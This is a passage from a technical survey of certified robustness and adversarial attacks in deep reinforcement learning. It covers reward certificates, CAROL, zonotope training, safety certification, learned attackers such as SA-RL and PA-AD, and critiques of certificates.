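Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of each possible return separately and add up the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds the mean return directly by solving an optimization problem. The adversary's budget limits how far it can shift the distribution of noisy episodes, as measured by f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The method finds the lowest mean return among all distributions within that limit. These include every distribution the adversary can produce, as well as some that no adversary could, so the result is a valid lower bound.

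The KL divergence is one member of this family. An adversary with total budget τ can cause a KL divergence of at most τ²/(2σ²), even if it reacts to earlier noise. At τ = σ, this limit is 0.5. For an agent that wins 90% of its games without an attack, this guarantees a winning probability of about 0.505 under attack. The bound of Kumar and colleagues is 0.61, so using the KL divergence would give a weaker guarantee.

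With a Euclidean budget and exact probabilities, no method can improve on their bound using only the distribution of returns. In a game whose return depends only on the first coordinate of the first noisy observation, a single shift can lower the probability of reaching every return threshold exactly to its bound. An optimization method can still help by handling sampling error better or by covering other kinds of budget. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates builds on the method of Mu and colleagues, say that this method extends to limits on the sum of absolute changes and on the number of changed coordinates.

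A mean return can hide occasional disasters, so Li and colleagues certify a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β < 0.

For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalizes variation more. At β = −0.1, a guaranteed return of 10 has a value of 10, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has a value of about 5.7.

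The same idea can raise a certificate on the ordinary mean. Suppose one agent always earns 100 and another earns 0 or 200 with equal probability, so both average 100. If τ = σ and we ignore sampling error, Kumar and colleagues' bound guarantees the first agent 100 but the second only about 32. So a steadier policy can have a higher certified return even if its average is slightly lower.

Li and colleagues therefore choose β for training separately from the β for evaluation. In tests on standard control tasks and a machine replacement problem, moderate risk aversion during training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for larger perturbation budgets, but too much lowered them. Both effects occurred even when they evaluated the agents on ordinary mean return.

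## CAROL and set-based training: from single steps to whole trajectories

Policy smoothing gives guarantees for whole episodes, but the agent has to act on observations with added noise. Per-step certificates don't require this noise, and in one case they also combine into a guarantee for a whole episode.

That case is a deterministic game in which every step of the clean episode has a certificate. An attacked episode starts in the same state, where the certificate guarantees that the policy takes the same action, so the game moves to the same second state. The same argument applies at every later step, so the attack cannot change the return.

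The argument also works in a game with random events, as long as the episodes being compared have the same events. If 95% of an agent's clean episodes have a certificate at every step, no attack within the budget can change those episodes. But few episodes may be certified at every step even when most steps have a certificate. If each step independently has a 1% chance of lacking a certificate, only about 13% of 200-step episodes have a certificate at every step.

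After even one changed action, the remaining certificates from the clean episode may no longer apply, because the agent may be in different states.

### How small deviations grow

With continuous actions, a per-step certificate only limits how far each action can move, so the clean and attacked episodes usually separate at the first step. Suppose the false reading at each step moves a robot by at most 0.01, and a deviation d left over from earlier steps becomes k·d one step later. The largest possible deviation then follows

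d_{t+1} = k·d_t + 0.01.

The closed-loop factor k combines the environment's response with the policy's corrections. It is below 1 if the robot steers back toward its original path, and above 1 if deviations grow, as when a pole starts to tip over.

| Closed-loop factor k | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.18 | just under 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
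| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 3,458 |

At k = 0.95, the deviation approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 but never reaches it. At k = 1.05, it exceeds 3,000. A real robot would fall long before that and the formula would no longer apply, so in this case the per-step limit of 0.01 guarantees nothing about the end of the episode.

This helps explain why SA-DDPG's tight limit on the action did not protect Hopper, while a much looser limit was enough for the pole-balancing agent. The general bound on lost return, with its constant α, is so weak partly because it has to hold for both kinds of environment.

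### Certification rates and worst-case reward

Games with only a few actions allow a more direct calculation. As in WocaR, bound propagation finds the actions an adversary might be able to cause in each state. Oikarinen and colleagues define the absolute worst-case reward as the lowest total reward over all sequences of these actions. If the policy and the game are deterministic, this is a lower bound on the worst-case return, like the result of CROP's tree search. However, searching all the sequences takes too long for full games.

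The greedy worst-case reward takes only one episode to compute. At every state, the agent takes the possible action with the lowest Q-value, and the tester adds up the rewards. The absolute search includes this sequence of actions, so the greedy value is never lower than the absolute worst-case reward.

The greedy value can be too high, though. Suppose an adversary can cause either of two wrong actions, with Q-values of 4 and 6. The greedy calculation picks the action with the Q-value of 4. But Q-values ignore later attacks, and the other action may lead to a state where the next perturbation ends the game without any reward. The greedy value can also be too low if the bounds admit a harmful action that no allowed observation would cause. It is therefore an estimate of the worst-case return, not an upper or lower bound.

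Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two values on the first 80 steps of Freeway, where the outcome was whether a RADIAL agent scored its first point. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness levels, the two values agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy value was too high in the other three. This is encouraging, but the test covers only a short stretch of one game, in which the agent could score only one point.

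On full games, an agent can look very different judged by its greedy value than by its certification rate. The table gives results at ε = 1/255.

| Game and agent | Steps certified | Score under gradient attack | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 60.2% | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
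| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 75.5% | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 71.8% | 975 | 852 |

On Pong, RADIAL-DQN had no certificate at about 11% of steps, yet it won every point even when it took the lowest-valued possible action at each of those steps, so the choice of action evidently mattered little there. SA-DQN's uncertified steps on RoadRunner were more worrying, since the same test reduced its score to zero.

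That zero does not prove that a real adversary could reduce the score to zero. Because 40% of the steps had no certificate, the calculation had many chances to pick a harmful action that no observation could cause. At the same budget, the learned attacker of Liang and colleagues still left SA-DQN with at least 36,000 points. These values are also estimates. RADIAL's value on RoadRunner is slightly higher than the agent's clean score of 44,495, probably because scores vary between games.

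### CAROL: bounding the return with a learned model

A robot has infinitely many possible actions, so a search cannot try them one by one. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, introduced CAROL, which passes boxes of states and actions through the policy and through a model of the environment. The model is a neural network that learns to predict the next state and reward. CAROL trains it with an existing algorithm called MBPO, which also lets the policy practice inside the model. To bound the return from a given starting state, CAROL repeats four operations at every step:

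1. It widens the box of possible true states by ε, so that the new box contains every observation the adversary can show.
2. It passes this box through the policy to get a box of possible actions.
3. It passes the boxes of true states and actions through the model to get boxes for the next state and the reward.
4. It widens the results by ε_E, an allowance for the model's error, and adds the reward to a running total.

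The bound is the lower end of the range of total reward. Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a two-step task in which the state starts at 1 and the agent's action equals the number it observes. The reward and the next state both equal the state plus the action, apart from noise that averages to zero. Without an attack, the rewards are 2 and 4. If observations can be off by 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the second state lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The total is therefore at least 4, compared with 6 without an attack.

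Here the bound is exact, because an adversary that lowers both readings by 0.5 achieves it. Box bounds are much looser when the policy corrects deviations. Suppose the next state is x + a and the policy's action is a = −x/2. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the next state must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the true closed-loop factor is 0.5. The box calculation treats x and a as unrelated, so it adds [0.9, 1.1] to [−0.55, −0.45] and gets [0.35, 0.65], which multiplies the deviation by 1.5. If the deviation starts at zero and each step adds up to 0.01, the true deviation stays below 0.02, but the calculated limit exceeds 66 after 20 steps.

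CAROL's training loss is

L = L_normal + λ·(R_clean − R_min − Δ).

L_normal is the ordinary policy loss, R_clean is the reward of an unattacked run in the model, and R_min is the lower bound for that run. The designer chooses Δ, the largest acceptable loss of reward. If R_clean is 3.0, R_min is 2.4 and Δ is 0.5, the possible loss of reward is 0.6, which exceeds Δ by 0.1, so the second term is 0.1λ. The weight λ rises while the possible loss exceeds Δ and otherwise falls, but never below zero.

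The formula allows training runs of any length, but Yang and colleagues used single-step runs in all the experiments. In practice, then, CAROL was trained over no longer a horizon than RADIAL, although its certificates covered several steps.

The accompanying theorem bounds the true worst-case return R over T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)^T]·C.

R̂ is the average lower bound over N sampled runs. The second term allows for sampling error, and Var is the variance between runs. The third term covers cases in which the model is wrong by more than ε_E, which happens with probability at most δ_E at each step. Yang and colleagues use δ_E = 0.1. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one can reach 65% over 10 steps and 88% over 20.

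C bounds the effect of such errors and contains (L_E·L_π)^T, where L_E and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy. This is the same geometric growth as in the robot example. If L_E·L_π is 1.05, the part of C that depends on T rises from 261 at 20 steps to 6.9 million at 200.

The proof also omits the direct effect of one state on the next. A policy that always takes the same action has L_π = 0, so the formula implies that no error carries over to later steps, even in an environment that amplifies errors. Replacing L_E·L_π with L_E·(1 + L_π) would fix this but make C larger.

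Yang and colleagues report certified returns as values of R̂, which include the allowance ε_E but do not subtract C. They estimated ε_E from states that random policies visit, because measuring the model's error everywhere was infeasible, but a trained robot may reach states where the model is less accurate.

Yang and colleagues trained the policies with ε = 0.05 or 0.075 but certified them only at ε = 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at this smaller ε, CAROL gave no useful bound once the horizon reached 10 steps on Ant or 20 on HalfCheetah. Full episodes of these tasks can last 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to both the accumulating effect of the attack and the looseness of the bounds, although they used a tighter method than IBP for the final certificates.

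CAROL still had higher certified returns than SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO when all three used the same separately trained environment models. Setting ε_E to zero raised the bounds and allowed longer certificates on Walker2d, but CAROL's certified returns remained the highest. The next table gives average returns over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under the attack that, at the training ε, changes the action most.

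| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL made MBPO far more robust on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its lead over SA-PPO on Ant is negligible. Its clean return on HalfCheetah also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,402. The attack used in these tests is mild, and against SA-PPO on Hopper it is much weaker than the robust Sarsa attack.

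CAROL takes about twice as long per training step as MBPO. Its theory assumes that randomness in the environment adds the same kind of noise in every state. A robot that slips more often on ice than on dry ground would violate this assumption.

### Set-based training with zonotopes

A zonotope can preserve the link between a state and the action that responds to it, which a box loses. It is a set of the form

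{c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q·g_q, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1}.

The vector c is the center, and each generator gᵢ is a direction in which the set extends. In the earlier example, the state is 1 + 0.1β and the action is −0.5 − 0.05β, with the same β in both. Their sum is 0.5 + 0.05β, which correctly shows that the deviation halves.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train DDPG agents on sets of possible observations. Each set is centered on the true state and has one generator of length ε for each coordinate. A linear layer transforms the center and the generators exactly. The algorithm replaces each activation function with a straight line and adds a generator that covers the approximation error. The final set therefore contains every output that an allowed perturbation can cause.

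For the critic, the loss is

½(c_Q − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(diameter of Q),

where Q is the set of possible Q-values, c_Q is its center and y is the usual training target. The diameter is the difference between the highest and lowest values in Q, and η sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving the diameter lowers the loss by the same amount whether the set is large or small.

The ordinary policy gradient updates the center of the actor's action set, while a similar penalty shrinks the generators. This penalty can apply to the set of actions, the set of Q-values or a mixture of both. If it applies only to the actions, the critic can be an ordinary network, and training takes 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary DDPG. Using sets in both networks takes four to five times as long as DDPG.

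Like CAROL in its experiments, this method propagates sets through only one decision during training. After training, a reachability analysis provides the proof for the whole trajectory. Starting from the initial state, the CORA toolbox uses the system's equations of motion to enclose all the states the system can reach, adding new observation error at every step. If the reward is the negative distance from a target, the farthest point of each set gives the lowest possible reward at that step. For example, if the target is at 0 and the position lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the reward is at least −0.6. The discounted sum of these values is a proven lower bound on the return.

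Wendl and colleagues tested small networks on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and simulated quadrotors. They could verify set-based agents for perturbations up to nine times as large as for the other agents. The agents also differed in how long four toolboxes took to verify them on the navigation task. The table gives these times in seconds, with a dash where verification failed.

| Toolbox | Ordinary agent | Set-based agent |
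|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | – | 4.5 |
| NNV | – | 1,903 |

Agents trained on gradient attacks did well against those attacks, but their proven returns were no better than those of ordinary agents, so the training did not make them easier to verify. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such training protects only against the attack it uses. This doesn't follow from the proven returns alone, because a low bound may mean either that an agent is vulnerable or that the sets around its trajectories are loose.

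The most robust set-based agents were also the most cautious. One quadrotor climbed more slowly and took longer to reach its target, which lowered its proven return when perturbations were small.

Wendl and colleagues could test their Hopper agents only with random noise and an attack, because existing toolboxes do not support the dynamics of MuJoCo robots. CAROL can produce certificates for such robots, but the certificates cover only a few steps and depend on a learned model. Reachability analysis covers complete runs of simpler systems, but its guarantee applies to a real machine only if the equations and the assumed error limits are correct.

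### Certifying safety instead of return

A lower bound on the return does not necessarily rule out a crash. In one driving simulation, a car earns 0.5 for high speed, 0.1 for staying in the right-hand lane and −1 for an unsafe state. If it drives fast in that lane for ten steps and then crashes, its return is still 5. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) therefore certify that the agent never enters an unsafe state, and leave efficiency to ordinary training.

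Unsafe states are easy to define by vehicle positions but not by image pixels. Wu and colleagues split the policy into a perception network, which estimates the positions from the image, and a Q-network, which chooses an action from the estimates. The simulator provides the true positions during training, so the perception network can learn from correct labels. They call this approach partially supervised reinforcement learning.

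To certify a policy, their algorithm TASC first bounds the position estimates over all images within ε of the true one. It then bounds the Q-values over those estimates, which gives the set of actions an adversary might cause. Starting from the unattacked trajectory, TASC raises ε in small steps. Whenever a new action becomes possible, it simulates what would follow and checks every branch for unsafe states. It returns the largest ε for which it finds no unsafe state.

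This resembles the search for the absolute worst-case reward, but TASC can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe state. If the action sets contain every action the adversary can cause, the result never exceeds the true safe limit. If they contain exactly those actions, it also falls short of that limit by at most one step in ε.

TASC requires a deterministic environment, a known starting state and a simulator that can continue from any state. These conditions are realistic for tests before deployment. On the road, the car's true state is unknown, so a certificate computed there would also have to cover uncertainty about the starting state.

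Wu and colleagues tested TASC on a highway, a two-way road and an exit lane. They counted collisions and coming within one unit of distance of another vehicle as unsafe. TASC explored less than 5% of the possible action sequences at the shortest horizon, 5 steps, and less than 0.001% at 15 steps. Exploring so few sequences made the search practical, though 15 steps covers only a short period of driving.

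Neither ordinary training nor training on attacked images gave a useful safety certificate. The most consistent method combined two losses. The first was RADIAL's loss, applied to both networks together, and the second penalized the perception network when the bounds on its position estimates were far from the true positions. RADIAL alone had the best certificates or rewards in some scenarios but did relatively poorly in others. The second loss also made the position estimates more accurate than RADIAL's, which helps engineers understand why a car made a particular decision.

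### Reliability tests for black-box policies

All these methods need access to the policy's weights. A company that buys a policy from a supplier may only be able to send it observations and receive actions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this situation. The buyer runs 10,000 independent episodes at each noise setting and counts an episode as a failure if the agent does not complete the task or exceeds a limit on safety costs. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, then gives an upper limit on the true failure probability. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5%. The 90% confidence level applies jointly to all the noise settings in a test.

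Because the test combines both kinds of failure, a policy can't pass by completing the task unsafely or by staying safe without completing it. With a simulated four-legged robot, an agent trained with TRPO failed to complete the task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%. An agent trained with a version of TRPO that penalizes safety costs failed by at least one standard in 0.8% of episodes, with an upper limit of 1.04%, so it passed. With a simulated car, an agent trained with the penalized version failed in 4.6% of test episodes, but its upper limit was 5.1%, so it did not pass.

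Noise in the observations did far more harm than noise in the actions. On a navigation task, the safety-trained agent failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and 3.0% with the stronger of two levels of Gaussian noise in its actions. When GS and colleagues added equally strong noise to its observations, it failed in 68%.

CORE-RL also computes a lower bound on the average reward, but the published bounds are too loose to be useful. In one case, the average was 26 and the lower bound was −274. The formula subtracts an amount proportional to the range of possible returns, and these figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000. If the buyer could justify a range of 100, the formula would subtract only 1.5.

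The test assumes that the simulator behaves like the real environment and that the real noise follows the same distribution as the simulated noise. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics or a deterministic environment, but its guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the worst observation. Suppose one in a million observations within the noise range makes a robot crash. Ten thousand episodes of 100 steps contain a million observations, so the test would produce about one crash, and the policy would easily pass. An adversary who knew which observations make the robot crash could cause a crash in every episode.

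## Learned optimal adversaries as a test

If very few observations make a robot crash, random noise will rarely produce one of them. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to find the observations that do the most harm. An optimal attacker is the strongest possible test of a trained policy.

### The attacker's decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst attacker of a fixed, memoryless policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. The states of this MDP are the true states of the environment, and the attacker's actions are the false observations it can show. Its reward is the agent's reward with the opposite sign. If the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

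Σₐ π(a|ŝ)·p(s′|s,a).

These probabilities are fixed because the policy and the environment do not change. The penalty for showing an observation outside B(s) is too large for any later reward to offset.

In the three-state example, the attacker loses 1 if it shows S1 when the true state is S1, because the ordinary optimal policy then moves and earns 1. The attacker loses nothing by showing S2 instead.

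The strongest attacker, like the best policy of any ordinary MDP, needs neither randomness nor memory. But if the agent has a memory, its next action also depends on earlier observations, so the attacker has to take them into account.

For robots, Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker as a neural network in 2021. The network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the allowed box. The agent acts on the result, and PPO updates the attacker to lower the agent's reward. Training the attacker requires running the agent many times, but not access to the agent's weights. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the robust Sarsa attack left an ordinary PPO agent with a return of 268. SA-RL made it walk backwards and lowered its return to −872.

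Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when naming this attacker because a network trained on samples may miss the worst attack. They trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest return. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tried 216 settings of SA-RL against a Walker2d agent with a clean return of 4,472. Most of the attackers left the agent's return between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who had trained a single attacker would probably have concluded that the agent was robust.

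### PA-AD: choosing the action first

A video game frame has thousands of pixels, so SA-RL must learn to set thousands of numbers at every step. Sun and colleagues avoid this with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). It relies on the fact that the environment responds only to the agent's action, so two false observations that cause the same action do the same harm.

PA-AD therefore splits the attack in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a target action for the agent, from at most 18 options in an Atari game. An "actor" then uses the gradients of the agent's network to search B(s) for an observation that causes this action. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses how to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that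 at least one of the strongest attacks always lies at this limit. For robots, the actor searches for the observation whose resulting action is closest to the director's target. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD requires access to the policy's weights.

Both attacks plan ahead, unlike simpler ones. Suppose a car can take a detour worth 5 or drive to a junction where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong turn 0. An attack that always prevents the best action sends the car on the detour, so the car earns 5. An attack that plans ahead lets the car reach the junction and misleads it there, so the car earns 0. Sun and colleagues proved that four common types of step-by-step attack, including the one that maximizes the change in action, can miss the worst case in this way.

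On Pong, with ε = 0.0002 (a twentieth of one brightness level), SA-RL lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score only from 21 to 20. A one-step gradient attack lowered it to −10. PA-AD, trained for as many steps as SA-RL, made the agent lose every point.

PA-AD is also optimal only in theory, because the proof assumes that the actor always finds the observation it is looking for. In practice, the actor takes one gradient step against ordinary Atari agents and 30 against robust ones, which may not be enough to find it.

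### One agent, many attacked returns

Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on standard PPO agents in their 2025 comparison of ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives average returns.

| Robot | ε | Clean | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
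| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The attack that maximizes the change in action reduces the Walker2d agent's return by only 3%, while PA-AD reduces it by 93%. On Hopper, the agent keeps nearly ten times as much return under the robust Sarsa attack as under SA-RL.

SA-RL and PA-AD search for the same minimum, so when their results differ, at least one has missed it. PA-AD missed it by at least 744 points on Hopper, and SA-RL missed it by at least 1,709 on Ant. Neither attack is reliably stronger, even on the same task. Sun and colleagues found the opposite order against a different PPO agent on Hopper, which scored 160 under PA-AD and 636 under SA-RL.

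SA-PPO agents, which learn to keep their actions stable, also did much worse under the new attacks than under the two attacks from the 2020 paper that introduced SA-PPO. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results at the same values of ε as above.

| Robot | Clean | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
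| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

On Ant, the attack that maximizes the change in action did no damage, while PA-AD made the robot walk backwards. The penalty still helped, since PA-AD reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return on the same task to −2,580. It helped most on HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO kept more than two thirds of its clean return under every attack.

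The Walker2d row gives another reason not to take the word "optimal" literally. The learned attacker of 2021 lowered the agent's return only to 2,908, whereas Zhang and colleagues had already lowered the return of what appears to be the same agent to 2,076 in 2020 by combining their two attacks.

### Alternating training and memory

An agent might learn to remove its worst weaknesses by training against a learned attacker that finds them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues called this alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The algorithm freezes the agent and trains the attacker for one round, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent, and repeats. Their earlier attempt to attack PPO agents during training had failed, but it used a much weaker attack.

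A frozen attacker shows each false observation with a fixed probability in each state. The agent then faces a partially observable MDP, in which the best policy usually depends on earlier observations and actions. Earlier observations narrow down the possible true states, as they do in the defense of Venkatesh and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the small grid where a one-cell error repeatedly drove the exactly optimal policy into a trap. They froze the attacker and used a standard solver for partially observable problems to find the best response. The resulting controller had eight memory states and almost always reached the target. But it was optimized against only that attacker, so a new attacker trained against the controller might still defeat it.

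Such solvers cannot handle simulated robots, so the agents for those tasks used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, selected the one with median robustness and attacked it in six ways. The table gives the lowest average return across the six attacks. "SA" stands for SA-PPO's penalty on changes in action.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and SA |
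|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

SA-PPO outperformed ATLA without memory on Hopper and Walker2d in Zhang and colleagues' results, although their text says the opposite. With an LSTM, ATLA did better than SA-PPO on those two robots and worse on the other two. Memory helped little without ATLA, as the lowest return of a PPO agent with an LSTM was 784 on Hopper and −886 on HalfCheetah. ATLA with both memory and the penalty did best on every robot.

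Much of that lead disappeared under PA-AD, which none of these agents had been trained against. It lowered the combined agent's return from 3,239 to 1,224 on Walker2d, not far above SA-PPO's 1,042, and from 3,765 to 220 on Ant. Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the attacker in alternating training, which raised the lowest return to 2,248 on Walker2d and 2,986 on Ant. On Hopper, the new agent's return was 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, which suggests that the agent had partly adapted to the attacker it trained with.

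Li and colleagues argue that training against a strong attacker can also stall at a poor policy. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training. It gave higher returns, both with and without attacks, than training against the strongest attacker throughout.

### Fragile networks and weak policies

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. One is a fragile network, which misreads its input, for instance the position of the ball in Pong. The other is an intrinsically weak policy, which fails even if the network makes no errors, because it is optimal only when observations are exact. In their account, the SA penalty addresses the first weakness and ATLA the second.

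The distinction works well in simple cases. The grid agent had no network, so its weakness lay in the policy. In Pong at ε = 1/255, by contrast, an SA-DQN agent won every point with a certificate at every step, which shows that the task allows a policy that is both robust and perfect. The ordinary agent's defeat must therefore come from what its network learned.

Robot failures are harder to classify because a slightly wrong joint angle usually describes another pose the robot could be in. If the robot falls, the network may have chosen a bad action for the reported pose, or it may have chosen an action that suited the reported pose but not the actual one.

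Two results fit Zhang and colleagues' account. On Hopper, SA-PPO could not match the ATLA agents' return under attack, however heavily the researchers weighted the penalty, and at the largest weight its return without an attack fell to 1,436. On Ant, which has 111 state coordinates that give an attacker many ways to mislead a network, ATLA did badly until they added the penalty.

However, the two methods address overlapping weaknesses. The penalty makes a policy take similar actions in neighboring states, which would change even a policy stored in a table. Training against an attacker can also make a network less sensitive. A cleaner experiment would compute the exact optimal policy for a simple robot and attack it. Any return lost would be due to the policy itself, and a trained network's additional loss under attack would be due to the network.

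### Bounds from below and above

No attacker within the budget can break a valid certificate. If an attack pushes the return below a certified bound, the proof or its code contains an error, or the certificate was statistical and this is one of the rare cases where it fails. The worst-case return therefore lies between the certified lower bound on the return and the lowest return any attack has achieved, apart from sampling error in the measured averages.

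In Sun and colleagues' tests of SA-DQN at ε = 1/255, the room left for an attacker ranged from small to large. On BankHeist, where about 98% of steps have a certificate, the agent scored 1,237 without an attack and between 1,233 and 1,237 under six attacks, including PA-AD. Such a small drop is expected when so many steps are certified, although even 98% does not prove a bound on the score.

On RoadRunner, about half of the steps have no certificate. PA-AD was the strongest of the six attacks and lowered SA-DQN's score from 46,440 to 38,652. Since SA-DQN's greedy worst-case reward on this game was zero, the true worst case could be between 0 and about 38,700. A stronger attack would reduce the upper limit, and tighter bounds might raise the lower limit.

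Robustness is much less reliable beyond the certified budget. In the WocaR experiments, RADIAL-DQN scored 1,366 points on RoadRunner under PA-AD, a learned attack, at ε = 3/255, compared with 23,766 under random noise of the same size.

These Atari agents also had an easier task than usual. Sun and colleagues point out that the agents saw one frame at a time instead of four, and that SA-DQN chose among at most six actions. On the full version of BankHeist, PA-AD at 1/255 reduced the score of an agent trained with the SA penalty from 1,029 to 836. That agent used the policy-gradient method A2C, so the game settings may not fully explain the difference.

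### Attacks outside the perturbation set

A certificate covers only the changes in B(s), and a harmless-looking change to an image, such as a one-pixel shift of the camera, can be far outside that set.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari agents on image changes including blur, rotation, shifts, and altered brightness and contrast. Agents with certified adversarial training were less robust to these changes than agents with standard training. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this work as evidence that certified training limits generalization.

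Korkmaz's result is a serious objection to calling these agents robust without naming the perturbation. But Korkmaz goes too far in concluding that the effort to make policies robust has been misdirected, since an ordinary DQN agent can lose every point on Pong to a change of one brightness level. The certificates also remain valid, because they never covered rotation or blur.

Defenders can reply that the box is only a convention and that SA-MDP theory allows any perturbation set. A rotation depends on a single number, the angle, so a designer could try to bound the network's outputs over all rotations of up to three degrees. In the CARRL experiment on Pong, Everett and colleagues similarly checked every possible shift of the ball. The designer still has to know in advance which changes to expect.

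Most robust training treats the perturbation at each step separately, but real errors can persist over time. A GPS receiver, for example, may be off in the same direction for minutes. If 100 readings of a fixed position are each off by 0.1 in a random direction along a line, their average is typically off by about 0.01, but averaging does not help if they are all off in the same direction. An agent with memory could therefore learn to filter out random errors and still fail when errors persist.

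Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, train agents against perturbations that are linked over time. Their method, GRAD, treats the agent and attacker as opponents in a game and looks for an approximate equilibrium. On continuous control tasks, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods to both linked and independent perturbations. A valid certificate still holds under linked perturbations as long as each one stays within B(s), because its proof covers every sequence of allowed perturbations.

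Certificates for a finished policy also do not protect against tampering during training. For example, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prove in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* that attacks that randomly disguise how the environment works cause a minimum loss whatever the agent's defense.

Cullen and colleagues make the broadest case against relying on certificates, and one of their arguments concerns the choice of norm. An ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 on an Atari frame covers a change of one brightness level in all 7,056 pixels at once, but not a change of two levels in a single pixel. It therefore doesn't cover a speck of dust on the lens, even though the speck affects almost none of the image.

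They also point out that an input altered by an attacker can still receive a certificate, so a certificate does not show that the input is genuine. Certificates may also help attackers by showing where an attack cannot succeed. An attacker with a limited budget for the whole episode could use the certified radii to save it for the least protected steps. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. This would not stop an attacker who has the weights and can compute the radii.

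Cullen and colleagues worry mainly about "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" leads operators to neglect other protection. They consider the replies that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and that current methods are meant for experts, who understand the limits. They answer that false confidence can cancel out the improvement, and that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems.

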